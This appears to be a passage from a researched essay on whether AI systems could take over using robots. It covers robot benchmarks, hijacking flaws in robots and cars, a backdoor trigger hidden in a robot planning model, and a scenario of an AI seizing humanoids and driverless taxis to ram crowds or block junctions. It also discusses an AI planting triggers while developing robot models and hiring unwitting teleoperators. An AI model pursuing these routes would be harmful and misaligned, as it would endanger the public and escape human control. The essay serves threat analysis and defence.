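In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience spent a day in a warehouse trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that they were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team first drove its robot with the manufacturer's handset. The teams then had to connect a computer to the robot's camera and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and write a program for steering the robot. Finally, they had to get the robot to find and retrieve the ball on its own.

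The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude followed wrong advice, abandoned the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime, so the organisers gave it a hint.

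The team with Claude made mistakes of its own. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team was sitting at a table less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. The team also trained its program to recognise green balls, but the program failed when the ball was on green artificial grass. An AI steering a robot from a data centre could easily make the same kinds of mistake, because everything it knew about the room would come from its sensors and instructions.

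The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow most people.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. They ran three trials, in which a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved Claude's commands and each move to the next task. Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team that had used an earlier Claude model had needed 181 minutes for them, and the other team 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with the earlier model.

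Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so this progress came from general training. Most of the tasks consisted of finding the right way to connect and writing software, which models already did well. Three trials can't show that Claude is highly reliable, because a system that succeeded only 37 per cent of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Somebody also had to plug in the cable, so an AI without a helper could use only robots that were already connected to a network.

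Claude failed to get the robot to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and lined it up for a push, but controlled the push too poorly to bring the ball back. The human teams' attempts at autonomous fetching had also failed, although people using the handset could fetch the ball after some practice. They nudged it gently, saw where it went and adjusted the next nudge. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the result of each movement feeds into the next. Claude had to write a program that would make those corrections without a person watching. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do it too, given more time and better supporting software.

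They also point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control. Claude could tell the robot where to walk without having to work out how to move the legs.

### Gemini 4 Argon's loop of looking, moving and checking

Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon has controlled robots more directly. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, October 2026) includes videos of the model doing this and the instructions people gave it.

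In one video, Argon controls Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Spot has to throw drinks cans into a bin with a foot pedal, so it must balance on three legs, press the pedal with the fourth and drop each can while the lid is open. Argon first built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how objects move and collide, and practised there, where a fall could not damage anything. It then did the job with the real robot.

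The instructions also told Argon to have two agents check the work. One checked that the foot was in the right place on the pedal, and the other checked that the hand was over the open bin before Spot let go of the can. Each agent checked something different, so neither confirmed the other's judgement. If both were instances of Argon, they might also misjudge distances in the same way.

Another video shows a simple robot arm standing a fallen mug upright and putting a crumpled napkin in it. Argon had no training for this task. A camera on the arm's wrist takes a picture, and software draws a two-centimetre grid over it and marks where the gripper would close. Argon writes one sentence about what it sees and sends a command, such as to grasp at a certain point or to move down until the gripper touches something. The arm carries out the command, the camera takes a new picture, and Argon checks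 whether the movement worked before sending the next command. If a grasp has failed, Argon looks again and retries. The instructions allow for two to four commands for coarse work and up to 20 for delicate work.

People had already calibrated the camera, provided the grid and written the software behind each command. That software also handles anything that has to happen quickly, such as stopping the arm when the gripper touches the table. Argon can do the rest slowly because mugs and napkins stay where they are, unlike Claude's beach ball, which rolled away.

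Rao also describes Argon spelling its name with Scrabble tiles in 33 steps, but the hands and tiles existed only in video generated by another Google model. This is evidence of planning, not of physical skill. The videos of the two real robots show that Argon can do the tasks, but Rao gives no success rates.

Argon scored 87 per cent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical space. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google had tuned for robots and released less than three months earlier, scored 78.5 per cent, according to Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026). A general-purpose model can now do better than a recent specialised one, at least in understanding a scene.

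### Success rates for Gemini Robotics 2

Google released its VLA Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, while this one also controls the legs. Utomo reproduces Google's results for 11 kinds of task. The model used the same weights for all of them.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, using its whole body | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
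| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with two-fingered grippers | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sort various tools into a kit | 78.9% |
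| | Pick up and place general objects | 74.2% |

The light bulb results differ so much because screwing a bulb in requires the hand to keep it aligned as it turns, while unscrewing one tolerates more error. An AI that had to keep its own machines running would have to do a lot of work that needs this alignment, since repairs involve fitting and fastening parts as well as removing them. The simple grippers mostly did better than the five-fingered hands, and Utomo concludes that the extra joints made fine work worse. But the grippers and hands were tested on different tasks, so the table doesn't show which is better for the same job.

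Google also tested how well Gemini Robotics ER 2, its planning model, could direct a real robot. It scored 60.0 per cent when a VLA controlled the robot and 74.0 per cent when a person operated the robot remotely on the model's instructions. Utomo attributes the difference to people filling in what the instructions leave out and recovering from a bad grasp. If so, an AI with access to robots could get more out of them by hiring teleoperators. The teleoperators, like the workers in Amodei's footnote, would not need to know who employed them.

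The planner also often misjudges how far a job has progressed. It sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. It was much better at identifying a single important moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report 91.3 per cent accuracy on that test, with an average error of about one second.

Robots working together would matter a great deal in a takeover, but Google has published less about them. Hansen and Xu describe a humanoid and a two-armed Franka robot handing work to each other, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page says two robots can divide the labour of a single task. Neither gives a success rate, but failures could add up quickly. If each robot performed as well as it does alone, the humanoid would pick up an object from a table and the Franka robot would then put it in place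 in about 51 per cent of attempts, even if the handover never failed. Retries would raise that figure if the robots noticed what had gone wrong.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the car factory

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives results for seven of them.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
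|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The typical improvement was much smaller than the twentyfold rise for pastries. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task. The July and November tests must also have differed in the task, the robot or the model, so their figures don't form a single series. Gemini Robotics 2 managed a dustpan task 32 per cent of the time in July, but the earlier model in the November comparison never managed to sweep anything into a dustpan.

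Google also tried the new model outside the laboratory. The news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Apollo 2 robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots had to take metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a planning model kept track of the job. The success rate was 96 per cent.

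That is far better than most of the laboratory figures, and it comes from a real factory. But Google did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 80 to almost 100 per cent, whereas if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent.

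The job was also narrow, and the model had extra training for it. Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that a few weeks of this training improved performance considerably and that performance dropped little in the move to the real production line. A few weeks per job would be a long time for an AI that suddenly had to replace people in thousands of different jobs, unless it could train robots for many of them at once.

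Argon may make that easier. According to 智东西, Argon helped develop Gemini Robotics 2.5 by turning footage of real places into simulations and running thousands of practice attempts in them. It also analysed videos of robots failing, suggested causes, and tested improvements in simulation and on real machines. Many instances in a data centre could do most of this work for many jobs in parallel, although tests on real machines would still take time. General-purpose models might therefore contribute more by training specialised robot models than by controlling robots directly.

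Google has also worked on getting models to refuse dangerous requests. In a new test of hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary ones, Argon resisted 99.5 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. An outsider would find it hard to trick a planner like Argon into misusing a robot. The result is much less reassuring about a takeover in which the planner itself has the wrong goals, because nobody would need to trick it.

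### Videos and measured results

A video shows that a robot did something at least once, but not how often it failed. Parada mentions sealing a ziplock bag as an example of the delicate work that Gemini Robotics 2 can do, and the model succeeds at this in 40 per cent of attempts. A short clip also leaves out how long the robot paused beforehand and how often people had to reset the scene.

Most companies publish only videos of their robots. Utomo, who works for a firm that sells AI customer-service agents, looked for comparable figures from four of Google's competitors. Physical Intelligence gave results relative to another system, and Figure, Tesla and Unitree gave no success rates for individual tasks. Figure's evidence for Helix 02, the control system described in the first section, includes a four-minute video of a robot with a dishwasher. Google has received more criticism for its low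 scores than companies that published none, so the others have little reason to publish theirs.

Measured results also have weaknesses, because developers usually choose the tasks and run the tests themselves. Utomo quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News who said nearly every model now scores about 95 per cent on popular robot benchmarks, so most companies and researchers use their own benchmarks.

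It can also be unclear how much special training a result required. The Google DeepMind page says Gemini Robotics 2 can do tasks it has not been trained on. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* says Google used teleoperation, video and simulation to train the model for the tasks in its demonstrations. It adds that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Both accounts may be true if the new tasks are similar to ones in the training data. A robot repairing a damaged power station after a conflict might have to do tasks that are unlike those in its training data.

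### A hundred mistakes a day

In an example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 per cent of them right, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. To cut that to one, it would have to get 99.99 per cent right. Mistakes also accumulate within a job. If a job takes 20 movements, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of going right, the robot finishes without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time.

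Many mistakes do no harm if the robot detects them and tries again. In principle, one retry would reduce 100 failed movements to about one. But detecting mistakes is also difficult. According to Utomo's figures, Gemini Robotics ER 2 is right 82.4 per cent of the time when assessing from video whether a task has succeeded. If it checked every movement with that accuracy, and recognised successes and failures equally well, it would miss about 18 of the 100 failures and raise false alarms over roughly 1,700 of the 9,900 successful movements. Better checking may therefore improve a robot's work as much as better hands would.

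Some mistakes, such as dropping a fragile part, can't be undone. How much that matters depends on the robots' task. Robots that block a road or carry supplies can fail often and still be useful, especially in large numbers, but robots that maintain the AI's own electricity supply must be reliable, because one bad repair might shut down the computers that control them.

Conditions outside a laboratory make mistakes more likely. Rachman and colleagues note that a strong wind can still upset an advanced humanoid. In cluttered spaces, a robot also has to reach between objects without hitting them. Google added a mechanism to Gemini Robotics 2.5 that adjusts a robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate at which robots completed tasks safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people.

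### Whether robots will soon have skilful hands

Rao, who wrote about Argon in October, is a robotics director at Google DeepMind. In July he said that true dexterity was still a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. He also said that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. His company makes the models, so he has no obvious reason to play down what they can do.

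The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that VLAs and similar models will not power the robots of the future. One commenter Utomo quotes took the 36 per cent result for screwing in a bulb as support for LeCun. Another replied that language models had gone from 36 to 100 per cent on many tests within 18 months.

The November results support the reply on some tasks. Scores rose from 5 to 100 per cent with tongs and from 0 to 70 per cent with a ribbon, so the method has not reached its limit. The results are weaker evidence against Rao's point about learning. The car-factory job took weeks of extra training, and even the version of Gemini Robotics 2 that Google designed to adapt quickly needs a few hours and up to about 200 examples to learn to control a new type of robot. Simulation may get round this by letting a robot that learns slowly make thousands of failed attempts overnight.

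Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page credits the model with "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with folding trousers successfully 40 per cent of the time. The remaining improvement may also be the hardest. A roboticist quoted by Utomo said that it is easy to write a program that folds T-shirts 90 per cent of the time, but far more complicated to reach 99 per cent, or to fold them quickly, when the cloth is moving instead of hanging still. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, another robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in 5 to 10 years, though three years ago he would have said that it probably wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

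An AI might not need humanlike hands for everything. Grippers already insert parts with nearly 90 per cent success, and a factory laid out for robots could avoid most jobs that need fingers. But an AI would at first depend on today's power stations and chip plants, which people designed for human hands.

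## Taking over robots and vehicles already in use

Amodei answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by pointing out that they could take control of existing robots and cars. How much this would help them depends on how many such machines there are, how easily the AIs could break into them, and what the machines can do before they need recharging or repair.

### How many machines there are

Factories have most of the robots that do heavy or precise work. The industry federation IFR (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Robots for other professional work are scarcer. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

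Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues, and around 15,000 in 2025, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), to more than 22,000, in Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Rachman and colleagues cite 82,000 for the whole year, which would require manufacturers to ship about three times as many in the second half as in the first. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives a lower forecast of nearly 60,000. Shipments over the three years would total 78,000 to 100,000 humanoids, including those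 that have broken down by the end of 2026.

Chinese customers bought more than 85 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and few of the machines work anywhere important. Counterpoint Research estimates that entertainment, data collection and research together account for more than 60 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent, and warehouses and logistics for 5 per cent. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70 per cent. Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire to entertain at events.

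Driverless taxis are rarer still. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 in late 2025, and its biggest Chinese competitors had roughly a thousand each. Allowing for growth since then, 10,000 is a reasonable guess for the worldwide total. Drones and home robots are far more common. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025 alone, most of the wheeled robots presumably being vacuum cleaners.

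The running times below are typical of models on sale and vary with the load.

| Machine | Network connection | What it can do | Running time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Factory network, sometimes the internet | Repeat a precise task within reach | Unlimited, on mains power | Anyone on site, with a stop button or the main switch |
| Warehouse robot | The site's control software | Carry goods across flat floors | Most of a shift | Staff on site |
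| Humanoid | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, often the manufacturer's servers | Walk, carry light loads, hit someone | 2 to 5 hours | Someone nearby, with a handset or by cutting the power |
| Driverless taxi | Mobile network | Carry people, block a road, crash at speed | Several hours of driving | The operator, passengers, police |
| Small drone | Radio link, sometimes a mobile network | Film, carry a small load | 20 to 45 minutes | The pilot |
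| Robot vacuum | Home Wi-Fi and the manufacturer's servers | Film, record sound, get underfoot | 2 to 3 hours | Anyone who picks it up |

Owners don't always know about these connections. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Factories are also connecting more machines, because robots linked to a company's data systems are more versatile, according to Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*.

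### A robot that could infect its neighbours

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports their warning that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them without human help. The demonstration they published only made a robot reboot. They inferred the robot-to-robot spread from the fact that the flaw worked wirelessly and gave full access.

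At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a hijacked robot infected another that had no network connection, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. That confirms a single jump from one robot to another, but for an outbreak to grow, each infected robot would have to infect more than one other on average. Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, so an infection could spread through a showroom full of identical machines but not from a robot alone in a laboratory. The owners' settings and updates also matter, as TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes.

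Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, it said it had completed most of the fixes.

Other researchers soon showed that a hijacked humanoid could threaten a person. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes how Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its own controller. Then, on Qu's command, it rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist.

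At a congress in Hamburg the same month, Qu and two colleagues played a recording in which they controlled a G1 without touching it or knowing its password. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree told them it could fix this weakness only in its next generation of hardware, so the robots it had already sold will presumably stay vulnerable. In another recording, a robot whose software the researchers had altered punched a test dummy in response to a spoken codeword. Their network of thousands of hijacked robots was only theoretical. They also said that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s, which is hard to believe, since the estimates above imply that it shipped roughly 11,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

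### Thousands of vacuum cleaners through one server

An intruder who gets into a manufacturer's servers can reach many robots through them, without the robots having to infect one another. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated with DJI's servers, and the servers then gave him an owner's access to thousands of other people's machines.

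Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that Azdoufal gained access to nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. It also reproduces a social media post that puts the number at more than 10,000, perhaps because the post counted other DJI devices. Azdoufal could reach live cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. He demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge, who watched thousands of machines check in and whose account appears in exde601e's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). According to the social media post, the flaw also allowed control of the robots' movements. But Azdoufal chose not to exploit it, so nobody has shown one person moving thousands of them.

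DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, and it installed fixes automatically on 8 and 10 February. It could repair the whole fleet within days through the same central connection that had exposed it. If an AI tested such a flaw on a few machines, the manufacturer might therefore fix it before the AI could use it on the rest. But TechSpot reports that Azdoufal later found more weaknesses, including one so severe that The Verge withheld the details.

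Cars have similar connections. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep on an American motorway while a journalist who had agreed to take part was driving it. They demonstrated this on one car, but the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the same weakness.

### A trigger hidden in the robot's model

Attackers can also compromise a robot before anyone switches it on. Computer scientists at Binghamton University tampered with a language model that plans a robot's tasks, and presented the work at a robotics conference in autumn 2026. When asked to cut an apple, a model like this normally lists the steps of finding the apple, putting it on the board, finding the knife and so on. When the request contained a secret trigger word, the altered model produced a different plan, and the robot cut at a dummy hand with a fake knife. DeGeurin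 (2026) describes the test in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

The altered model still planned ordinary tasks normally, so an owner could use it for months without noticing anything wrong. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a success rate of nearly 100 per cent across several models. That figure presumably measures how often the trigger produced a harmful plan, since the attack on a real robot was demonstrated but not tested in a long series of trials. *MuTRAP* (2025), the paper on the attack, concludes that the threat "can be fatal", which it inferred from a demonstration with a fake knife and a dummy. The same team has designed a defence in which a language model checks for signs of such an attack before the robot moves.

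An outsider would need access to the model's training to plant a trigger. An AI that helps develop robot models, as Gemini 4 Argon already does, might have that access as part of its job. Karnofsky's story includes robots with hidden access of this kind. The AI would still have to send the trigger to every robot at the right moment, and an inspector who found it in one copy would know to look for it in the others.

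Text in a robot's surroundings can also mislead its model. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes such attacks on AI models for driving, emergency drone landings and drone searches. The attacks affect only a machine whose camera captures the text, so they could cause a crash but would be a poor way to take over a fleet.

### If an AI seized every humanoid and driverless taxi at once

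No known flaw would give anyone control of all these machines, which come from many companies and run different software. But AI models are getting better at breaking into systems, and two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Access to their systems might be enough to reach most new humanoids. Suppose an AI takes control of every networked humanoid and driverless taxi at once.

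Of about 80,000 humanoids, perhaps half would be working, charged and online. If each of those 40,000 ran for two hours, their total hours of activity would equal those of 10,000 people working one eight-hour shift. If ownership in China matches recent sales, about 34,000 of the robots would be there and 6,000 elsewhere. Many would be in laboratories, showrooms and schools. Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs roughly 35 kilograms, so a locked door would stop it and two adults could probably hold it down. It could still hurt someone badly, especially a child.

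The 10,000 taxis would be much more dangerous because they are heavy, fast and already among crowds. In Nice in 2016, one man driving a lorry killed 86 people. If the AI drove even a tenth of the taxis into people, the attack could be among the deadliest in history within an hour. The AI could instead block a thousand major junctions with ten taxis each to delay the emergency services. Waymo's driverless taxis obstructed traffic without any attacker during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when they stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed.

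The operators would probably notice within minutes. They could order the cars to stop, but an AI that had taken over their systems might have locked them out. Mobile phone companies could disconnect the fleets. That would stop any machine that depended on a distant model, but not one that already had its models and new instructions on board. Police could block roads and tow away cars. The remaining cars would run out of charge, since a taxi with a range of 350 kilometres lasts seven hours at 50 kilometres an hour, and someone at the depot usually has to plug it in. By the end of the day, most of the cars would be wrecked, blocked or out of power.

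This estimate leaves out the many millions of ordinary cars that receive software over the internet. These cars can't drive themselves, but if an AI could interfere with their brakes or steering, the death toll might be far higher. The AI might also do more damage through equipment that doesn't move. American security agencies worry that someone could remotely switch off foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

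The AI would need only surprise and a few hours to cause harm on this scale, but to hold territory it would need robots working continuously. If a humanoid needs two hours on a charger for every two hours of activity, only 20,000 of the 40,000 could be active at any time, and people could disable the chargers by cutting the electricity. The AI would also have no replacements for the robots it lost. If breakdowns and human resistance put 5 per cent of the remaining robots out of action every hour, more than half would be gone after 14 hours.

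An AI that took control of the 5 million industrial robots could use them to build things only while people kept working beside them. Industrial arms are strong and precise and run on mains power, and an AI that controlled a car plant's arms could wreck the production line in minutes. But to build anything, it would need parts delivered and someone to clear jams, replace worn tools and refit the line for a new product. The arms can't leave their positions to do these jobs, and IFR does not expect humanoids to become widespread as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term.

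### Stop buttons, isolated networks and signed updates

The emergency stop on an industrial robot usually cuts power to the motors through a separate circuit, so an intruder can't override it with software. A stop command from a handset or an app is much less protective. In Qu's demonstration, the humanoid didn't respond to its controller. But to press a physical button, someone has to get close to a moving robot. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for robot safety, point out that shutting down a fleet might require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They add that a dexterous robot might tamper with its own safety hardware.

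Owners can also keep robots off the internet. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree's customers to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. But the manufacturer then can't send the robot a security fix or an order to stop. A factory can partly avoid this problem by running its own control system on site, where staff can reach both the robots and the computers.

A manufacturer can use a secret key to add a digital signature to each software update, and the robot then refuses any update without a valid signature. This stops an outsider from installing altered software, unless another flaw in the robot lets them skip the signature check. It doesn't help if the intruder has the key, or if the manufacturer unknowingly signs a model that contains a hidden trigger.

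### Rules on robot security

Under the main American rule, which dates from 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) denies new models of foreign-made mobile robots the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. One reason the FCC (2026) gives is that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". The rule covers humanoids, robot dogs and robot vacuum cleaners if they weigh more than two kilograms with their docking station. It excludes cars, drones and fixed industrial arms, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The FCC had already restricted foreign drones in December 2025, and a separate rule bars certain Chinese and Russian software from new connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

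The FCC's rule does nothing about robots already in homes and workplaces, and shops can go on selling models that it approved earlier. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that manufacturers may keep sending those robots security updates until 2029. The rule depends on where a company makes its robots, not on how secure they are. A manufacturer can avoid the restriction if American components make up more than 65 per cent of a robot's value, even if the robot has the same kind of flaw as Unitree's. Foreign manufacturers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, but K&L Gates expects this process to depend more on commitments to move production to America than on technical security tests.

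The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most connected products, wherever they are made. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design new products to meet security requirements and provide updates for them. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and robustness in most advanced robots, although Alt and colleagues say engineers don't yet have good ways to meet these requirements.

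These rules mainly protect robots from foreign governments, criminals and careless manufacturers. They would be much less useful against an AI that a manufacturer had put in charge of writing its robots' software, because the manufacturer itself would sign and distribute that software.

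## Whether AI could do without human workers

If an AI killed or drove away everyone who could resist it, it would also lose the people who repair its servers, run its power stations and make its chips. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this objection in an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, writing that few if any robots were agile enough to mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers. He returned to it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra uses the term to mean that AIs could keep themselves running and go on making more copies if every human died.

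Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do without human workers within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee had earlier given a similar figure, though neither knows of a proper count.

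The objection applies mainly to an AI that aims to get rid of people. Human rulers have relied on others to grow their food, and Cotra points out on her blog Planned Obsolescence that AIs might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work.

### What one data centre needs

The New Carlisle data centre described in the first section is a good example, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Meta's published figures suggest how often hardware on this scale fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of them. Meta's earlier training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according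 to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). If each server held eight GPUs, that was about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, so the rate seems to have fallen.

With eight GPUs to a server, 700,000 GPUs would fill 87,500 servers, which would have about 200 interruptions a day at Meta's lower rate. This estimate is rough because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, and it may be too low. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a job with 100,000 GPUs, which would mean about 560 a day for 700,000.

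Many failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a smaller study with 256 GPUs. At those rates, a restart would not be enough for about 55 to 155 of New Carlisle's 200 daily interruptions.

An AI could do much of the diagnosis. Meta's software already searches for the server that has caused a job to hang, and it found the right one in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. Faults that silently corrupt calculations are harder to trace. Meta's staff traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days, but this work is also done at a computer. Replacing the faulty part, however, is physical work. The most common cause of interruptions was the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same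 package as the processor, so a technician usually has to replace both.

Breakdowns also matter less when a data centre runs separate instances than when it trains a model. One broken GPU can halt an entire training job, although *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that the Llama 3 run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time training because software handled the recovery. A failed server that runs instances stops only the ones that depend on it, so a site could leave broken servers in their racks for months and run fewer copies.

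It could not treat its electricity supply that way. Backup generators usually have fuel for a day or two. After that, the site depends on a power station, a fuel supply, transformers and many kilometres of line, all of which people maintain.

New chips have the longest supply chain. In Cotra's outline, it starts with mines that produce very pure quartz. Plants turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines etch circuits into the wafers. For Nvidia's chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the etching with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. Each of these companies has its own suppliers.

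Lee doubts that written instructions would be enough to run this chain. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by experiment, badly at first. Her reply depends on the chip factories being able to work badly for a while, which would be possible if the AIs had plenty of working chips to run on in the meantime.

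### Jobs that robots do in data centres today

Robots already move heavy server racks and track inventory at several Meta sites, and Meta is now testing them on repairs. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes two-armed robots that handle cables in Iowa, a machine on a scissor lift that reseats components in Ohio, and a simple robotic finger that presses power buttons. The test robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*. One Meta worker expects that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some jobs. Other workers complain that the robots spend too long charging. Meta says it needs more workers because it can't find enough skilled people for everything it is building.

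In laboratory experiments described on Microsoft's *Project Silica robot picking* page, one robot arm pushes cables aside while another plugs a network component into the port behind them. Data centres are among the easier places for robots to work because they have flat floors and identical racks.

A data centre would need few robots if they were good enough. Suppose New Carlisle had 155 repairs a day, each took a robot four hours, and each robot spent half the day charging. About 50 robots could do all the repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centres in orbit, where robots would have to do the routine repairs, estimates a similar workload. Its figure is about 70 repairs or replacements a year for each megawatt, which would be roughly 210 a day at 1.1 gigawatts. However, conditions in space are very different,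 and the study includes power and cooling equipment. It also lists robots that can rescue other robots among the technologies engineers still have to develop, and a data centre on the ground without people would need those too.

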